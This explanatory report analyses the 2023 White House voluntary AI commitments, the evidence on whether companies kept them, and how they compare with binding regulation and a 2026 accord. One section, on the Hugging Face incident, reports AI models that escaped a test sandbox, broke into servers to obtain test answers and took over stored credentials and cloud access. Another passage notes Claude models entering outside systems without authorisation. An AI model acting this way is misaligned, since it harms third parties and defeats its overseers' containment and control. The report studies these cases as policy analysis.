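# The July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments versus binding regulation

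## What the companies promised in July 2023

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems. Seven American companies made them to President Joe Biden's administration on 21 July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises have no legal force of their own, unlike a binding rule, which is a duty set by law or regulation that a public authority or court can enforce. In July 2023 the United States had no federal binding rule written for the most capable AI models, so the promises served as a substitute. People have argued ever since about whether the companies kept them, whether voluntary promises are adequate, and whether these ones hindered legislation or helped bring it about.

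OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors and rivals rushed into generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) described public fascination mixed with worry about deception and disinformation. In March 2023 more than 33,000 people signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Nobody expected that pause to happen, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can we best navigate the frontier of AI regulation?* (2023). On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House summary of the meeting (2023) lists three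 topics that the companies' July promises also covered: how open the companies were about their systems, how to evaluate and verify those systems, and how to secure them against attackers.

The July signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that these seven included most of the organisations able to build a frontier model. On 12 September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. It announced the sixteenth and last signatory, Apple, on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

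### The eight commitments

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). Some are much more concrete than others, and the verb in each commitment usually shows how concrete it is. The full July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups the commitments under safety, security and trust.

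**Safety.** Commitment 1 concerns red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harm or fail. A company commits to "developing" a detailed red-teaming regime for all major public releases of new models within scope, using outside experts as well as its own staff. The regime has to give significant attention to five matters:

- whether the model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain or use
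- whether it helps people find or exploit software vulnerabilities
- what it can do once connected to other systems and tools, including physical ones
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The company must also publish its red-teaming and safety procedures. This promise is fairly firm because a specific event, the release of a model, triggers it. But Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge than meets…*, pointed out that nobody had specified who the independent experts would be or who would judge their independence. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, found a more serious gap: the commitments contain no rule on how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release. A company could test a model, find something alarming, publish its procedure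 and release the model anyway without breaking commitment 1.

In Commitment 2, the companies promise only to "work toward" information sharing. They make a firmer promise to "establish or join" a forum where they develop shared safety standards. That forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but no company has promised to share any particular information. A company could arguably meet the commitment by joining a forum and sharing nothing.

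**Security.** Commitment 3, on model weights, has the firmest language. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Companies "will treat" the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. They will restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, set up a robust programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment. It probably helped that the companies already wanted to do this. Fist noted that training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars and that the resulting file had huge commercial value.

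Under commitment 4, a company promises to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses in systems within scope, or to add its AI systems to its existing bug bounty programme. This promise is easier to check from outside than most of the others, because outsiders can see whether the company invites reports and pays for them.

**Trust.** Commitment 5 covers provenance data and watermarks, which are data or hidden signals showing that AI made a picture or recording. Companies "agree to develop robust mechanisms" for marking audio and visual content. The mark should identify the service or model, but not the user, and each company will also build a tool for checking whether an item came from its system. Content that nobody would mistake for reality is exempt, as are the default voices of AI assistants. The commitment does not cover text. Caleb Withers of CNAS called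 that a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the day worked mainly in text, though he conceded that paraphrasing or further editing can generally defeat a watermark. The duty to mark content applies only to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermarking system, and there is no deadline for developing one, so a slow company need not mark anything in the meantime.

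Commitment 6 is to "publish reports" for all significant new public releases within scope. The reports "should include" the safety evaluations conducted, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company may leave out details about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. Kahn thought the companies were mostly already publishing this sort of information.

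Commitment 7 is worded more vaguely than the commitment on bug bounties. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", to advancing safety research and privacy, and to protecting children. It is possible to check whether a bug bounty exists, but hard to say what would prove that a company had failed "generally" to empower a team. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the wording doesn't specify what would count as satisfactory advancement of privacy or protection of children.

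Commitment 8 is even looser in practice, because almost any large AI company could cite something it was doing in each area covered. Companies "agree to support" research on AI that can help with climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. They also promise to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology.

### Which models the promises cover

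A one-sentence scope clause near the top of the text narrows these promises considerably. Where the commitments "mention particular models", they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The July text gives examples of that frontier: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers only models more powerful than the "current most advanced model produced by" the signatory itself.

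The scope limit applies only to commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, because each refers to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". These include most of the commitments that are specific enough to check. Commitments 2, 7 and 8 contain no such reference and apply to all of a company's models, but they are mostly too vague to check.

The likely reason for the September change is that several of the eight new signatories, including Adobe and Salesforce, were not trying to build the world's most powerful model and might never have had a model in scope under the July wording. The revision also softened the language. Companies now commit to red-teaming "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and to considering the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Neither the September text nor its announcement makes clear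 whether the seven July companies adopted the new wording.

Meta released Llama 2 in the same month as the announcement. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) puts its performance below GPT-4 and PaLM 2 and roughly level with the older GPT-3.5. The July text did not cover a model of that strength because, as Fist noted at the time, it excluded anything equal to or weaker than GPT-4. The September text could cover it. On AGI Eval, a set of exam questions, the largest Llama 2 model averaged 54.2 against 47.6 for the largest model of Meta's previous generation, according to Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023). If that predecessor was Meta's best, then Llama 2 beat the company's own record and would have met the September test.

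The September text does not cover a cheaper model that a company sells beside a stronger flagship, however many people use it. In 2025, OpenAI offered GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, alongside its stronger reasoning model o3. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-4.1 "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". GPT-4.1 therefore falls outside the text, because it was not more powerful than the best model OpenAI had produced. Read literally, the word "produced" could also exempt any model a company releases after building a stronger one that it keeps in-house.

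Whether the July text covers GPT-4.1 depends on the word "current". If "current" means July 2023, the text covers models more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries. That almost certainly includes GPT-4.1, which beat GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, by 21.4 points on a standard test of software tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. If "current" means the day of each release, the threshold rises as the industry advances, and GPT-4.1 is not covered because o3 was already ahead of it.

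| New model | July text, "current" fixed at July 2023 | July text, "current" moves with time | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than GPT-4, but its maker's best so far | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| Stronger than GPT-4, weaker than its maker's flagship | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| Stronger than GPT-4 and its maker's best, but behind a rival's | Covered | Outside | Covered |
| The most powerful in the industry | Covered | Covered | Covered |

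Both readings of the July text are defensible. The list of named models favours measuring the frontier at a fixed date, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took the clause to cover "the next generation" of models. But a "frontier" by nature moves, and the White House offered the named models only as examples. If the date is fixed, the promises cover more models every year, until they include nearly every general-purpose model a signatory releases, even the cheap ones. If the frontier moves, they cover only models that are the most advanced on the day they are released, and a company whose models are always slightly behind the leader's never has to produce a safety report.

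No version of the clause defines "overall more powerful" either. OpenAI reported that one small model in the GPT-4.1 family scored 80.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 9.8% on a coding test. The company has to judge whether a model with such uneven scores is more powerful than GPT-4 "overall".

Commitment 3 protects weights that are "proprietary and unreleased", so a company that publishes its weights on purpose has not broken it. The fact sheet of 21 July, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), adds that weights should be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called that line "a gaping hole". One day after Meta published Llama 2, somebody posted a version with the safeguards removed. When Kahn asked Meta how its open releases fitted the pledge, a spokesperson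 answered that openness lets a wide community find and fix vulnerabilities, and that Meta had tested Llama 2 for safety. The fact sheet requires only that a company consider the security risks of an intended release, and Kahn expected Meta to argue in future that it had "considered" them.

Kahn also wrote that another leak like that of Meta's first LLaMA model, whose weights got out without Meta's permission, would clearly violate the pledge. That is too strong, because the July text does not cover models of LLaMA's strength. The loophole for deliberate release removes only the duty to guard the weights. If an open model is powerful enough to be in scope, the promises on red-teaming and public reporting still apply to it.

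### How the promises end, and what they leave out

The companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This clause gives no end date and does not specify whether regulations from Congress, a federal agency, a single state or a foreign government would count. It is also unclear whether a law on, say, safety reports alone would end all eight commitments or only the one it replaced. The commitments did not end with the change of president; Wang and colleagues note that they stayed in place after Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded.

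In its introduction to the July text, the White House described the promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and added that managing the risks of AI would take new laws and enforcement. The introduction was not part of the list that the companies adopted, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full list without it. The list itself describes the commitments only as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Microsoft went further the same day, when its president, Brad Smith, backed licensing for highly capable models, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing them.

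The commitments lack most of what a lawyer would look for in a contract. The companies took them on "immediately", but none of the work has a deadline. No agency or auditor has to check the work, and no company has to report its progress on the eight promises. Fist wanted a way for companies to prove that they had done enough, because in security especially "there's a big difference between doing something on paper" and doing it well. Davis Wright Tremaine observed that the announcement contained no terms on enforcement or compliance, but the firm thought the Federal Trade Commission might use existing consumer law against a company that broke a public promise.

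The commitments also don't define a breach. To judge the companies, Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and write their own criteria for passing each one. Two of the researchers applied the tests separately and agreed on about 76% of their 480 initial judgments. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments.

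## Whether the companies kept their promises

A company can keep a voluntary promise in three senses: it can show publicly that it did what it promised, do the work without showing anyone, or do work it would not have done without the pledge. There is fairly good evidence on what the companies showed publicly, much less on what they did privately, and almost none on whether the pledge changed their behaviour. The clearest shortfalls are in safety reporting, because the companies had promised to publish those reports.

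### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues carried out the fullest assessment. They applied their 30 tests to all 16 signatories and counted only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. For tests about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. When the two scorers disagreed, all four team members discussed the score and settled it together. A company earned a point if they found enough public evidence that it had done what the test required, so a zero could mean either that the company did nothing or that it published too little.

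The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership itself earned a company two points, one on each of two tests of information sharing, but dropping those tests only narrows the gap between members and other companies from 34 percentage points to 30.

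Scores varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Number of tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Bounties for outside reports | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

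The two averages for weight security differ because of one company, Palantir. The paper's main text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17%. The appendix gives Palantir all three points by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. This raises the average to 22.9%. The lower figure is the better measure, since Palantir had shown nothing about guarding weights. The default points also raise Palantir's total from 37% to 47%, and the overall average of 53% includes them.

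Default points matter more for watermarking. Eight of the sixteen companies had no flagship model that generates images or sound, yet each received all four watermarking points. Cohere, for example, scored 13 out of 30 (43%), but would have 9 out of 26 (35%) without the four tests that did not apply to it. Adobe and Inflection tie at 11 out of 30, but Adobe earned its watermarking points by building a labelling system into its products, while Inflection received its points by default and drops to 7 out of 26 (27%) without them. Removing the 32 default points across all sixteen companies lowers the total from 256 out of 480 (53%) to 224 out of 448 (50%).

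Wang and colleagues scored bug bounties too harshly. Commitment 4 accepts either new bounties or an extension of an existing programme, but they scored the two options as separate tests, so Google got only one point out of two for adding generative AI to its existing programme. If either option is enough, eight of the sixteen companies could show that they had kept this commitment, and the average score for it rises from 34% to 50%.

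Secrecy biases the scores against the companies too. A company with a strict but secret programme for guarding its weights scores zero on weight security, the same as a company with no programme. The secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of the defences could help an attacker. The 17% average is therefore weak evidence that companies guarded their weights badly. Announced work did not always earn a point either. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no points for them, because the researchers found no evidence that the exercises covered the right kinds of risk.

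### Missing and late safety reports

Failure to disclose is much stronger evidence against a company under commitment 6, because the companies promised to publish this information. All sixteen described what their models or products could do, which also helps sell them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Five got the point for reporting the results of adversarial testing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI got both points. Amazon and Google described their red-teaming but did not publish the results they had promised.

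Some of these zeros are debatable. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia had all published safety results, but lost the point because these did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The commitment allows companies to withhold some details of that kind, and it applies only to models covered by the scope clause.

Two releases in 2025 show how much the commitments' wording allows. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a short report on performance and safety, about three weeks later. People were already using the model by then, but Commitment 6 sets no deadline, so the late report does not clearly break it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. This was a breach only if the July text applies and "frontier" means the frontier as it stood in July 2023.

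### What journalists found in 2024

Evidence on what companies did in private comes mostly from journalists. For the first anniversary of the pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing, outside reporting and public reports. She included comments from outside researchers but relied heavily on the companies' own accounts. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI policy, was more critical in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*. She saw "some good practices" in how companies treated their own products, but thought they were far from good governance.

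Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also from 2024, cites Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work. He said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also said that OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on bounties, citing a 2023 OpenAI document as evidence that the programme covered model issues. A later change of policy does not obviously explain the disagreement.

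A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, which is one of the five matters listed in commitment 1. Meta did test for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor, the spokesperson said. The company's admission is unusually good evidence of a gap between promise and practice, though the gap is a breach only if the commitment covered Meta's models.

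The same article recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the Post. We can probably learn more about safety at OpenAI from this account than from any published score. But commitment 1 sets no minimum length or quality for testing, so even a rushed test could satisfy it.

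The companies' own statements tend to be more favourable. In a February 2025 letter published by the Brennan Center (2025), Amazon wrote that it continued to invest in safety and security in line with the commitments, including through red-teaming. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon one of the three points for red-teaming. They found evidence of testing by its staff, but none of testing by outsiders or of tests for self-replication.

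### Later scorecards

Nobody has published an update of the Wang study that runs to late 2026. Two broader scorecards are more recent, but neither measures compliance with the 2023 commitments.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Disclosure fell less than the scores did. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several of the tests harder that year and added four companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. Only six of the thirteen companies had signed the White House commitments. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power, which the 2023 commitments do not require them to disclose.

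Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a later scorecard published in July, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. The reviewers' most serious complaint was that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The retreat matters for how far anyone should trust a voluntary promise, but it did not break the 2023 commitments, which contain no promise to pause.

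### Whether the pledge changed anything

The companies were already doing some of what they promised. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would be red-teaming their models before release anyway. In the appendix to the Wang study, both of Meta's points for commitment 8 rest on documents from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on one from 2019. The commitments could not have prompted this work, even though it counted toward them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better.

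The commitments' most plausible effects involve new institutions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they promised to establish or join such a forum. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models before release. Given the timing, the commitments may have prompted both steps, but the companies had other reasons to take them, such as wanting to shape future standards.

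The *AI Safety Index* allows a rough comparison with companies that never signed. The four signatories in the index took the top four places, and the other five companies (Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) got a D- or an F. But four of those five did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. The signatories are also large American developers that the press and Congress already watched closely, which could explain both why they signed and why they publish more. A fair test would need similar companies that did not sign, but there were hardly any in 2023 because the White House had recruited most of the organisations able to build a frontier model.

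### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that the incident should end the illusion that voluntary initiatives can replace government rules. Despite the scale of the incident, it is not obvious whether OpenAI broke any of its 2023 promises.

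OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their code packages and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

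Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's later, fuller technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had also missed warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

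At least two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public when OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). The main driver of the attack was another model, a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release.

Commitment 1 requires red-teaming only for "major public releases", so it never applied to the prototype. It did apply to the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the break-in does not show that OpenAI skipped that testing or did too little of it. Commitment 1 requires companies to test for hacking ability, among other things, and the text contains no rule about keeping a model contained during a test. Commitment 6 also applies only to public releases, so OpenAI did not have to publish a report on the prototype.

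A breach of commitment 2 would also be hard to show. OpenAI had promised only to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities. It published its findings and worked with Hugging Face on the investigation, and a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

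The best argument that OpenAI broke a promise concerns commitment 3, under which it agreed to keep the weights of unreleased models in "an appropriately secure environment". The prototype was very likely covered, because it was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers, agents exploited another flaw and then gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

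That environment hardly seems secure, but the commitment is meant to prevent the unauthorised release of weights. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the Axios account mentions stolen weights or indicates that the breached systems held any. There is good reason to suspect that OpenAI broke commitment 3, but no proof, and the word "appropriately" is vague enough for OpenAI to dispute it.

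## Whether promises without penalties are adequate

The 2023 commitments would impose no penalty on OpenAI even if somebody proved that it had broken commitment 3. Promises without penalties are adequate only if the promised measures address the main risks, companies carry them out without the threat of punishment, and outsiders can tell when a company does not.

Few supporters defend all three claims. In 2024 several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step, which is a much weaker claim. President Donald Trump has come closer to defending all three. On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of six AI companies signed a second voluntary pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

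### Whether the measures address the main risks

The 2023 commitments covered several of the dangers that worried experts most, including help with biological weapons, hacking and the theft of model weights. They also took effect immediately, when Congress had passed nothing comparable. A law takes longer and can go out of date. On the day of the 2026 accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had already made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

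Pledges also go out of date. The 2023 red-teaming promise did not cover the unreleased prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. The 2026 accord fills this gap, and supporters can cite it as evidence that pledges are easy to rewrite. Its signatories promise to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't hack into systems. But the accord came more than three years after the original pledge, and only after the attack.

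Companies can adopt a pledge quickly, which is a good reason to have one while there is no law. The flexibility of pledges is a weaker argument against passing a law, because Congress could fix the duty and the penalty in a statute and let an agency update the technical details.

A deeper objection is that neither pledge limits how fast companies develop or release models. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, blames "race dynamics" for developers' unsafe decisions. He thinks the only way to reduce the harm is to change those dynamics and impose regulation and robust legal liability. If he is right, even a company that does all the promised testing may move too fast to act on the results.

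### Whether companies will act without a penalty

Companies have some selfish reasons to keep their promises. They already want to protect valuable model weights from thieves, and they need customers to trust them. "Safety is how trust is earned," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the 2026 signing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Many people still need persuading. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

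Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the 2026 accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom innovation needs. He pointed out that innovation includes better safety and security, not just more capable models. On this view, strict rules could slow some of the work that makes AI safer.

OpenAI provided the best recent evidence that a company will restrain itself. The day before the signing, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman said that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Holding back a finished model is expensive, so the halt is much stronger evidence than a statement of good intentions.

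OpenAI also provides some of the best evidence against relying on promises without penalties. Duball summarises a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face attack and that the company ignored staff concerns about security. Concern for its reputation may well have restrained OpenAI in September 2026, after a very public failure, but it hadn't done so early enough to prevent the attack.

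Good intentions may not be enough when companies compete. Suppose two companies would each prefer to spend an extra month on testing if the other did the same. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so each has a reason to rush unless it trusts the other to wait. A joint pledge can help because each company knows what its rivals have promised. But the pledge offers little reassurance if nobody can check whether rivals are keeping it and those that break it face no penalty.

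Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He said it was crucial for the leading labs' intentions to match the public interest, and warned that hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved.

Companies also have more reason to keep a voluntary promise if they expect breaking it to lead to a stricter law. In 2023 the White House presented the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations. But hours before the 2026 signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". This removed much of the threat of regulation that might have made the new pledge work.

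Liability, which Pascal favours, would give companies a different incentive, because a court can make them pay for harm even if no regulator foresaw it. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, brought under a California computer-crime law. But courts act only after the damage is done, and the rules for AI agents are unsettled. In 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", citing uncertainty about which laws apply.

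### Whether outsiders can tell

Anyone can easily check some of the 2023 promises, such as whether a company has published a safety report or offers a bug bounty. Companies have also disclosed failures that outsiders might never have found. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

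Outsiders know much less about the quality of the work. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, told Transformer in 2024 that even when companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, nobody outside knew the results or exactly what the companies had tested for. He thought they had built "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. The text of the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology, an underlying problem that O'Brien and Miller noticed on the day of the 2023 announcement.

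Trump has argued that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is an equally good reason to doubt that government inspectors could inspect them well and that the public could notice a broken promise, so it doesn't favour self-regulation.

Another argument for pledges is that they let policymakers see possible rules in action before writing them into law. This is a sensible use of pledges, but secrecy weakens the argument because policymakers can learn from a trial only if they can see how it went. The argument also treats voluntary promises as preparation for law rather than a replacement for it. In 2023 Michael Depp, a researcher at CNAS, wrote that moving beyond nonbinding statements would require action by Congress and international agreement. A year later, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer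 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

### What the FTC can do about a broken promise

The 2023 commitments create no new enforcement power, but an old one may apply to them. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC listed what it has to show in a deception case:

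1. A company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. It was likely to mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The matter was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone. A first case often ends in an order to stop, and breaking that order can lead to large fines. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the settlement.

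If a signatory released the most powerful model in the industry and never published the safety report it promised under commitment 6, the FTC could point to a specific public promise and a release that contradicted it. The company might answer that it meant the promise in 2023 and changed its plans later. That defence would be weak if it had left the promise on its website, because customers could still have relied on it.

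The company's better defences would be that the model falls outside the scope clause, or that the report is merely late, since commitment 6 has no deadline. Neither is decisive, because the test is what a reasonable consumer would understand, and fine print does not always correct a misleading impression. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, though the company could try to rebut that by showing that almost nobody chooses a chatbot because of a White House pledge. The FTC would have a plausible case, but it could lose.

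An FTC case over the promise of "advancing privacy" in commitment 7 would probably fail at the first step, which is showing that the promise was false, because a company could point to almost any privacy project as an advance. The agency would have a stronger case over a more specific promise made elsewhere, such as a statement in the company's privacy policy that it does not train models on customers' conversations.

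In 2026 the FTC began investigating METR and two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). On 4 October Stan wrote that formal demands would probably follow within weeks.

As described, the investigation does not appear to rest on the 2023 commitments. The FTC may still build a deception case by comparing the companies' actual safeguards with what they told the public. But it could also allege an unfair practice, which requires no promise. It would then have to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

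### What the 2026 accord contains

Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both accepted the 2023 commitments, attended the meeting but declined to sign. xAI had never signed the 2023 commitments.

The document is a single page of text plus a page of signatures. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

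- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).
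- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

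The companies that signed the superintelligence accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They acknowledge in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), but the accord contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase with no legal force, and compared it to a constitution, though no court can enforce it as one.

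| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 6 |
| Role of outsiders | Help with red-teaming and report weaknesses | Assess the company's controls |
| Who receives the findings | The public, through safety reports | A committee of the company's board |
| Watermarks, bug bounties and public reports | Promised | Not among the four steps |
| Deadlines | None | None in the text |
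| Penalty | None | None |

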